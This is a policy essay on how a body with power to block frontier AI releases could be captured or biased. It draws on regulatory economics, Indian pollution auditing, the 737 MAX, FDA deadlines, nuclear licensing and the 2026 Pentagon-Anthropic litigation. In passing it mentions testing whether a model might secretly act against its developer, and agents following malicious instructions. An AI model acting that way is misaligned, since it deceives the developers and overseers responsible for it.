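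AI may not follow this pattern. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Its greater concern is that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, might press a central regulator to block useful systems.

Stigler's evidence was also weaker than his conclusion. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, and only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant. He acknowledged that the results were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The airlines later became a counterexample when Congress opened their routes to competition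 in 1978 over the objections of most large carriers. The board closed a few years later.

The industry doesn't always win, so Stigler's argument is best read as a prediction about the direction of pressure on regulators. He thought it pointless to lecture railway regulators about the public interest. He wrote that getting different decisions would require changing the regulators' political support and rewarding them on a basis unrelated to their services to the railways.

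### The price of silence

In 1986, Tirole built a model of how large that reward would have to be. He and Laffont applied it to regulation in a 1988 paper, which they published in a journal in 1991.

The model has three levels, from top to bottom: a principal, such as Congress; a supervisor, such as a regulatory agency; and a firm. Congress wants good regulation but cannot inspect the firm itself. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low. The supervisor sometimes discovers the truth and sometimes learns nothing. It can't forge proof, but if it has proof that costs are low, it can show Congress the proof or hide it and claim to have found nothing.

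If Congress doesn't find out that the firm's costs are low, it pays the firm as though they might be high. The firm keeps the difference, so it is willing to give up part of that money to keep the supervisor quiet. In AI, the firm is a developer that knows its model has a dangerous fault, and it avoids a delay if the supervisor stays quiet.

Call the developer's gain from silence G. The developer would never spend more than G on keeping the supervisor quiet, and some of what it spends is lost on the way. A bribe may lead to prison, and a lavish dinner is worth less to an official than its price. Laffont and Tirole assume that each dollar of benefit to the supervisor costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. The fraction that can get through is therefore f = 1/(1 + λ), and the supervisor can receive at most f × G. If the principal pays a reward R for disclosing the proof, the supervisor does best by reporting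 honestly when

R ≥ f × G

If R is any smaller, the developer can offer the supervisor more than the reward and still come out ahead.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault would delay a release by six weeks and each week costs the developer $40 million, so G is $240 million. An examiner could later take a job at the developer that pays $600,000 a year more than they would otherwise earn. Over four years the extra pay would come to $2.4 million, or 1 percent of G, and the reward for reporting the fault would have to be at least that much.

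| Arrangement | Gain from silence | Fraction that gets through | Smallest sufficient reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | $240 million | 1% | $2.4 million |
| Limits on later jobs | $240 million | 0.1% | $240,000 |
| Limits on later jobs, and a one-week delay | $40 million | 0.1% | $40,000 |

The body pays the reward only when an examiner finds a fault. If one review in a hundred finds one, even the $2.4 million reward averages $24,000 per review, which is trivial compared with the cost of a delay.

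The assumption that nobody can forge proof is a problem because whether a model is too dangerous to release is partly a matter of judgment. An examiner who earns $2.4 million for a serious finding has a strong reason to describe a minor fault as serious. Rewarding alarming reports would replace false approvals with false refusals. The body would do better to reward accuracy, which requires someone else to check the examiner's work.

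Examiners also need to be checked because a captured examiner's record can look normal. An honest examiner with a 1 percent chance of finding a serious fault in each review has a 37 percent chance of finding none in 100 reviews. An examiner who hides every fault would also report none.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that the principal should reduce what the firm stands to gain or lose from the supervisor's report. A body that checks AI developers could do this by deciding quickly, or by letting a developer release a model with a suspected fault to a few customers while repairing it. But the most dangerous faults may justify a delay of many months, and developers have the greatest reason to hide those faults.

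In Laffont and Tirole's model, the distortions caused by opposing interest groups can add up instead of cancelling out, because each group wants the supervisor to hide different facts. A developer would want the body to ignore signs of danger, and a rival or campaigner would want it to ignore signs that the model was safe, so a body that gave in to both would be unreliable about both danger and safety.

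The model overstates the temptation in some cases. A developer whose product harms its own customers loses sales and may face lawsuits, so it would often want to know about the fault. A developer gains most from silence when the harm would fall on people other than its customers. The model also doesn't help if examiners share the developer's outlook and sincerely see no fault, because rewards can't make them report what they haven't noticed.

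### When polluters hired their own auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on the effects of changing auditors' incentives. The researchers worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

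The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A factory paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost around 40,000 to carry out. At the prices they charged, some auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

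The experiment covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report showed.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
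4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeated ones earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the factories under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported 7 percent of factories over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

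Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The reforms cut this to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit the researchers used to combine different pollutants. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Part of the estimate comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, so the size of the reduction is less certain than its direction.

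Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory can still secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and an auditor who hopes the factory will hire them again has a reason to be lenient even if someone does repeat them.

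Unlike the auditors, the regulator could close factories, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of those in the study. Factories responded to honest reports because they had reason to fear how the regulator would use the reports. Making AI evaluators more honest might have much less effect on a developer that nobody can stop.

### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

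The Gujarat regulator could get independent readings by sending engineers with standard equipment. Independent checks are harder when most of the people who understand a product work for the company that makes it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. These employees represent the FAA when they check a design, but the manufacturer pays them.

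The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a sensor gave a false reading.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but an international panel of aviation regulators had reached a similar conclusion in 2019, finding that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

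Boeing had some of the missing information. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee called it "inconceivable and inexcusable" that Boeing withheld this, although no rule required the company to share it. The committee also documented several cases in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA did not pass on safety information. In 2016 one of them raised concerns within the company but not with the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

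An earlier report by the committee, quoted by Good Morning America, found that Boeing had also played down how new MCAS was, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. The FAA relied on Boeing's description to decide what to examine closely, so a misleading description could keep its experts away from the part that most needed checking.

More experts at the FAA would not have solved everything, because a regulator can have the right expertise and still set it aside. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) relays the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". One such dispute, unrelated to the crashes, was about protecting the rudder cables from engine debris.

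FAA head Stephen Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the delegation system was not broken, though he accepted that it could improve. A year later, Congress passed a law that required the FAA to approve the individual employees who would represent it and created penalties for managers who interfered with them. The law kept delegation because the FAA had far too few engineers to do all the work.

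An AI body will face the same shortage. The 737 MAX is a good argument for having the body choose for itself which model changes to examine, even though it would be natural to review only those that the developer's own safety team classifies as major. The case also supports requiring the developer to hand over every safety test, including those that no rule specifically mentions.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

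In the best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy. Ten pointed to companies' influence over academic research, nine to their control of information, and seven to the status that makes officials inclined to trust the companies. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none.

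These numbers show how many experts mentioned each form of influence, not how often it occurs or how well it works. The study is also about policymaking, and no AI body with a veto has existed long enough for anyone to study its capture. Still, the answers suggest that a rule against bribery would miss most of what worries experts in the field. Two of the methods they mentioned, influence over research and over information, work by shaping what officials know.

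Developers now choose most of the outsiders who examine them and pay some of these evaluators, including Accenture and the external auditors under the White House Accord. An evaluator in this position knows it could lose the next contract if it writes a harsh report. Similarly, the OpenAI directors who run companies that buy OpenAI's products have a reason to want new models soon.

Refusing payment helps evaluators stay independent, and the investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack took none. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. For a research organisation, that access may matter more than a fee, because it attracts staff and donors and makes its publications important. A developer can therefore punish an unwelcome report by inviting someone else next time.

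State laws could greatly increase auditing. In 2026 California enacted two laws on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, and Illinois enacted SB 315. The effect of such laws will depend heavily on who hires the auditors.

SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let private organisations approved by California's attorney general certify AI models. A certificate would have made it easier for a developer to defend itself against lawsuits over harm the model caused. If developers can choose among certifiers, each certifier has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. The state could withdraw its approval from a lax certifier, but Gujarat's regulator could also strike off auditors, and false reports were still common.

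The original version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment can keep out incompetent auditors, and complaints may expose the worst behaviour, but neither changes who pays the auditor. In Illinois or elsewhere, any law that requires audits but leaves developers to hire the auditors risks creating a larger version of the market that failed in Gujarat.

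A state could instead charge developers a fee, put the money in a common fund like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, and assign the auditors itself. The fund would have to pay well. In Gujarat, honest audits cost nearly twice as much as audits under the old system, because taking samples costs more than making up numbers.

Random assignment would be harder. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. If there were four, the number OpenAI has signed up, each would do about a quarter of a developer's reviews, so both sides would have reason to stay on good terms. A steady income from a common fund might encourage more organisations to enter the field.

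Repeating a sample of the work looks more practical. If an evaluator reports that a model can't break into a test network, a second team can run the same test on the same weights a week later. The body could choose a fifth of the tests at random and pay evaluators partly by how often the repeat tests confirm their results. This would work for tests with a clear score, but less well for broad judgments, such as whether a model might secretly act against its developer, because two competent teams could honestly disagree.

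### What a body gains from being close

Keeping the body away from developers also has drawbacks. Most people who know how to train a frontier model have worked for a company that does it. If the body refused to hire them, it would have more trouble noticing a misleading test or a missing log. If it banned its staff from joining developers afterwards, many good candidates would not apply. Laffont and Tirole also note that such bans have serious drawbacks when few people have the relevant expertise.

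The prospect of a job in industry can make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of lawyers at the SEC, the US securities regulator. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had, on average, enforced the rules more aggressively, apparently because tough cases showed their skill. The pattern was less reassuring in some groups, including lawyers in Washington. An examiner who finds a subtle fault in an AI system might impress its developer in the same way, but a developer that has just lost six weeks of sales over the fault may be less inclined than a law firm to hire the person who found it.

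Good relations also help the body learn about problems. An engineer is more likely to mention a worrying result to an examiner they see every day than to a stranger with a list of questions. A body that treated every conversation as a possible attempt at capture would hear much less. Good relations can also speed up repairs, as with the flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that a body can keep much of this benefit. Its auditors were the same experienced people who had been filing false reports. They reported more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them and engineers who audited other factories repeated part of their work. An AI body could likewise hire from developers, pay its staff from a common fund, and keep them off reviews of their former employers for a few years.

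The body would still need some protection against sharing the developers' outlook, which pay cannot correct. Examiners from aviation or bank supervision would understand less about how a model works, but they might ask why nobody was monitoring a test when everyone trained in AI took the lack of monitoring for granted. They would need enough authority within the body to insist on an answer, since managers at the FAA were able to overrule experts who had already spotted a problem.

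## How blame, budgets and political superiors shape the body's decisions

Officials who are independent of developers can still decide badly, because they are more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous model than for blocking a safe one. Legislators will call them to a hearing if a model they approved causes a disaster, but the people a blocked model would have helped may never find out. The body's budget and its political superiors can increase this imbalance or reverse it.

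### A rule for decisions under blame

Suppose a body must approve or block a model, and p is the chance that the model is dangerous. If it approves a dangerous model, the public suffers a harm H. If it blocks a safe one, the public loses a benefit B. On average, the public gains from approval when

pH < (1 − p)B

The officials who decide feel only part of each loss. Let a be the share of the harm that comes back to them, as blame, dismissal or a bad conscience, and let b be the share of the lost benefit. They approve when

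paH < (1 − p)bB

The table works through two cases with H = 100 and B = 5.

| | Officials who mostly fear a disaster | Officials who mostly fear complaints about delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 |
| Shares they feel | a = 1, b = 0.2 | a = 0.3, b = 1 |
| The public compares | 2 with 4.9, and would approve | 10 with 4.5, and would block |
| The officials compare | 2 with 0.98, and block | 3 with 4.5, and approve |
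| Average loss to the public | 2.9 | 5.5 |

Officials' choices depend only on the ratio of b to a. Officials who feel a tenth of each loss make the same choices as the public would, though they may not try very hard to estimate p. With these values of H and B, the public would want to block any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 4.8 percent. The officials who fear a disaster start blocking at 1 percent, and those who fear complaints keep approving up to 14 percent.

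Blame is also limited, since an official can lose a job only once. Suppose officials feel at most 100 of the harm from a disaster, however large, and a fifth of any lost benefit. With H = 100 and B = 5 they are too strict, as in the table. With H = 1,000 and B = 50 the public's limit is still 4.8 percent, but the officials now compare 100p with 10(1 − p) and approve models with up to a 9 percent chance of disaster. The same officials would block too many ordinary models and approve too many of the ones that could do the most damage.

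The rule assumes that p is known, although most real arguments would be about its value. Officials who want a particular answer can convince themselves of an estimate that supports it. The rule also leaves out options between approval and refusal, such as a release to a few vetted customers, which may appeal to a nervous official because they spread the blame.

### Which mistakes get a drug regulator into trouble

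The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided on well over a thousand new drugs, and researchers can see what happened to the ones it approved. Alexander Schmidt, then its head, complained in 1974 that no congressional committee had ever investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that there had been too many hearings criticising its approvals to count. Its most famous employee, Frances Kelsey, won a medal from President Kennedy for holding up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries.

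That is how a high a and a low b look from inside an agency, but b can rise when the people who are waiting organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Four years later the agency adopted accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit. In 2021 it used this route to approve aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that patient groups badly wanted, even though none of the agency's outside advisers had voted to accept the one successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked.

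A developer that loses tens of millions of dollars a week to a delay knows exactly what the delay costs and can hire lobbyists to explain this to an AI body, so b may be high from the start. Harm may be hard to trace to one model, especially if an attacker used several, so a may be lower. The body would probably lean towards approval until the first disaster that people could clearly blame on it, and towards refusal for years afterwards.

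### Whether the approval standard is too strict

The FDA normally wants a trial that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked instead for the threshold that would minimize the expected harm to patients.

They put a number on the harm from each mistake, using US data on the death and disability that each disease causes. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, while rejecting a useful one leaves them with the disease. They assumed that a drug entering the trial had a 50% chance of working. They chose the threshold and the number of patients in the trial together, because a larger trial makes both mistakes rarer but makes patients outside it wait longer.

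In the paper's 2015 version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9 percent, about eleven times looser than the usual one. Most patients with this cancer die soon anyway, so approving a useless drug does them comparatively little harm, while rejecting a cure does them a great deal. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, the best threshold was about 1 percent, so the usual one was too loose. Out of 500 useless drugs, the usual threshold would let through 12 or 13, and the pancreatic cancer threshold about 140.

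These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Late-stage trials of cancer drugs fail more often than they succeed, and assuming a lower chance of success would make the best threshold stricter. The calculation also leaves out the price of useless drugs and the chance that patients taking one miss a better trial. If companies knew that weak evidence was enough, they might stop collecting strong evidence. The FDA is already more flexible about deadly diseases than a single threshold suggests, for example through accelerated approval.

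The study is therefore weak evidence that fear of blame makes the agency too strict. Frightened officials would be too strict about every disease, but the researchers found the agency too strict about some and too lenient about others. An old convention that doesn't vary with the severity of the disease would better explain this pattern. The convention persists in the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, the family of statistics these researchers use. The first approach the draft proposes for designing a trial is to calibrate it to the usual rate of false approvals (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, 2026).

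An AI body could make a similar mistake by setting the same limit on how often any model's safeguards may fail. That limit would be too strict for a model that can barely help an attacker and too loose for one that can design a pathogen.

### Deadlines and the money attached to them

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has promised to decide by set dates. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, and that no law made the agency meet the deadlines. But the fee programme lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and a record of missed dates would make those negotiations unpleasant. A deadline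 therefore raises b during the last few weeks of a review.

Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested the effect of deadlines on the FDA's decisions. They examined the approval times of all the new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the deadlines took effect, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before them. They then compared later safety problems among drugs submitted since 1993.

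Drugs that the agency approved in the two months before a deadline were later withdrawn or given serious safety warnings at four to five times the rate of drugs it approved at other times. Relias Media's *News Briefs* lists some of them, including the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, which caused liver damage.

Drugs approved just before the review deadline caused more trouble than drugs approved after it was missed, even though the later ones had taken longer to review. If the trouble arose only because difficult drugs take longer to review, the drugs approved after the deadline should have done worse. The pattern fits the idea that reviewers approved some drugs before their questions were answered in order to meet the deadline, and that the pressure eased once it had passed.

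The FDA seldom has to withdraw a drug, so the numbers are small, and the study's 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of withdrawal ran from 1.3 to almost 28 times as high. FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the dates were wrong and that correcting them left the association no longer statistically significant. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and maintained that the pattern remained. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues found it again in a larger analysis that also counted safety alerts. Approvals clearly bunch before deadlines, but it is uncertain how much more dangerous those drugs are.

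Nobody randomly assigned the deadlines, and faster reviews also brought useful drugs to patients sooner, so the study can't show whether the fee programme did more harm than good. The researchers did not want slower reviews. According to Psychiatric Times, they argued that relying more on staff and less on deadlines would be just as efficient without the added risk. The 30 days in the June 2026 executive order would become a similar deadline for an AI body if Congress made the review binding. A rule that automatically extends the review when a developer hands over test results late would at least stop the developer from using delays to shorten the time left for review.

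### The commission that promoted what it regulated

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. The commission's standing, budget and scientific reputation depended on the industry's success, so reactor delays hurt the commission directly.

The conflict became public over emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor core with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the simulated core. The commission issued interim rules and began public hearings in January 1972 that produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Scientists from its own laboratories testified that managers had played down their doubts. The officials who licensed reactors also had to request safety research from the division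 that developed reactors, and that division preferred to spend its money on a new type of reactor.

That same year Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser, suggested that the commission stop approving a type of containment building that relies on water or ice to absorb escaping steam. Joseph Hendrie, another official, found the idea attractive but replied that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". Several reactors with this type of containment melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, but they had also lost all electrical power in a tsunami, so the accident doesn't prove that Hanauer's ban would have been right. Hendrie's reply is still useful evidence because it shows that he weighed the harm to the industry from refusing approval, which few regulators record so clearly.

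Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Its promotional work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing. Most of the licensing staff moved to the NRC, and Hendrie became its chairman in 1977, but the law no longer made them responsible for the industry's success.

Critics now say that the NRC blocks too much. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of work preparing an application, and the safety review took about three and a half years. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees, including around $300 an hour for reviewing applications, so asking applicants more questions doesn't reduce its income. Coal kills hundreds of times more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution. If slow licensing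 kept coal plants open, it caused deaths, but nobody will trace a particular death to a reactor that wasn't built.

It is hard to say how much of the industry's decline the NRC caused. Utilities cancelled many reactors in the 1970s because electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and interest rates rose. NuScale got its approval, but its first project collapsed in 2023 when costs rose and too few utilities signed up for the power. The NRC licensed two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and the second didn't start commercial operation until 2024. Together they cost more than $30 billion, and bad planning and construction problems account for much of the overrun.

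Politicians have nevertheless acted on the criticism. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and accused it of guarding against remote risks without regard for the drawbacks of doing so. The next month he dismissed one of its five commissioners without giving a reason. The instruction to count benefits corrects a gap in the 1974 design. The deadline and the dismissal together are more worrying, because a commissioner who thinks a reactor needs another six months of review now has a personal reason to approve it.

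Separating promotion from regulation removed a bias in favor of the industry but may have created one against it. A body that checks AI developers could avoid both biases if its founding law required it to consider a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and a different agency promoted the industry.

### New names for the testing institutes

The British and American institutes that test AI models both sit inside departments that promote business. Neither can block a release, but both would be obvious sources of evidence for a body with that power. In 2025, their political superiors changed what the institutes were supposed to look for.

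Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using AI in public services.

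The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had served as a guise for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. CAISI kept the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and gained the tasks of evaluating foreign models and guarding American companies against foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome.

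In the rule, a minister who removes a kind of harm from an institute's remit sets a to zero for that harm, whatever the staff think of it. Narrowing the remit is defensible, because a team that tries to cover every social effect of AI may test none of them well, and a democracy can reasonably let elected politicians choose the priorities. The change was also smaller than the new names suggest. The British institute kept working on whether people could lose control of advanced systems, and both institutes kept testing models before release. However, neither government needed new legislation to make these changes, so the next minister could make others just as easily.

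### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the US government used its power as a buyer against a developer that wanted to keep two limits on its product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might declare it essential to national security and force it to supply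 the model without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic computing power and work for the Pentagon. Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute over a contract dispute, without any finding that a model was dangerous. The formal designation on 3 March was narrower and applied to defence work.

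Apart from its insults, the Pentagon had a serious concern that an army can't rely on a tool that may refuse an order or need its maker's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum supporting the designation, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

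Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also gave evidence that it couldn't see how the department used Claude, and couldn't change or shut down a model once the department had it. It had no technical means to enforce the limits in its contract.

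### Two courts and two laws

The government had relied on two different laws, so two courts heard the case. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its argument about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press.

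Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Much of her reasoning rests on officials' conduct at the time. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential a few days before designating it a risk. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "we are very close here" on a contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) highlights her conclusion that this conduct was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She also held that the law didn't allow Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated business with the company, but accepted that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

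Michael said afterwards that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The second designation was still in force because the federal appeals court in Washington, which was handling that case, had refused in April to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

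On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the two judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and no disagreement with the California conclusions.

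Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies may buy it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the court's reading of the law could apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder the government.

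In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

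Seventeen former national security officials also asked for a rehearing. They argue that Hegseth announced his decision four days before the formal determination and that his department supplied the reasons afterwards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They have a point about incentives, even if the majority read the statute correctly. Every careful developer trains its models to refuse some requests, but one that wants Pentagon contracts now has a reason to train them to refuse fewer, or to keep quiet about its doubts.

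### What a government can judge when it is also a customer

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting Claude too much. About three months later, the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models after a report that the safeguards on one of them were too weak. Both complaints could be right, since soldiers and the general public need different safeguards. But a company that gets opposite demands from departments under the same President will wonder whether safeguards are the government's real concern.

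The rule can include a government's own interests. Let C be what the government itself gains if this developer's model goes on sale, beyond the benefit to the public. Even if its officials feel the public's losses in full, they approve when

pH < (1 − p)B + C

With H = 100 and B = 5 again, a government that badly wants to use a model might have C = 3. It then approves the model at p = 0.07, because 7 is less than 4.65 + 3, although the public would be better off if it didn't. If the government is fighting the developer in court, C might be −3. The government then blocks a model at p = 0.02, because 2 is more than 4.9 − 3.

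The US government has several such interests. News reports in the California case indicate that the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, two months before Trump made its director responsible for deciding which models qualify for review. The government also took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. It takes 25 percent of the value of the H200 chips that Nvidia sells to China, so an official who refuses an export licence for those chips gives up government revenue.

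The American government also competes with other countries, mainly China, and this affects how it judges models from both countries. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominated. CAISI had orders to defend American companies abroad, which gave it a strong incentive to reach this result.

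The result may still be right, and outsiders can check it because DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips can repeat the tests. A government with a stake in the answer can still usefully report something this definite, such as whether a model can break into a particular network. It is much less reliable when judging how much delay a risk justifies, which customers should get a model first, or whether a supplier's restrictions are reasonable, because its own interests directly affect those judgments and no second laboratory can repeat them.

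## Dividing the power among several holders

A single holder of compute or release keys could abuse them even if no developer has captured it. It could approve one developer's models within days and delay a rival's for months. It could ask for money, shares or political loyalty before renewing a compute licence. With sufficiently capable AI, it could keep the best models for itself and use them to seize power. Dividing the keys among several holders makes such abuse harder, but it also changes how often the body makes honest mistakes and how fast it can act.

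### What a single holder could do

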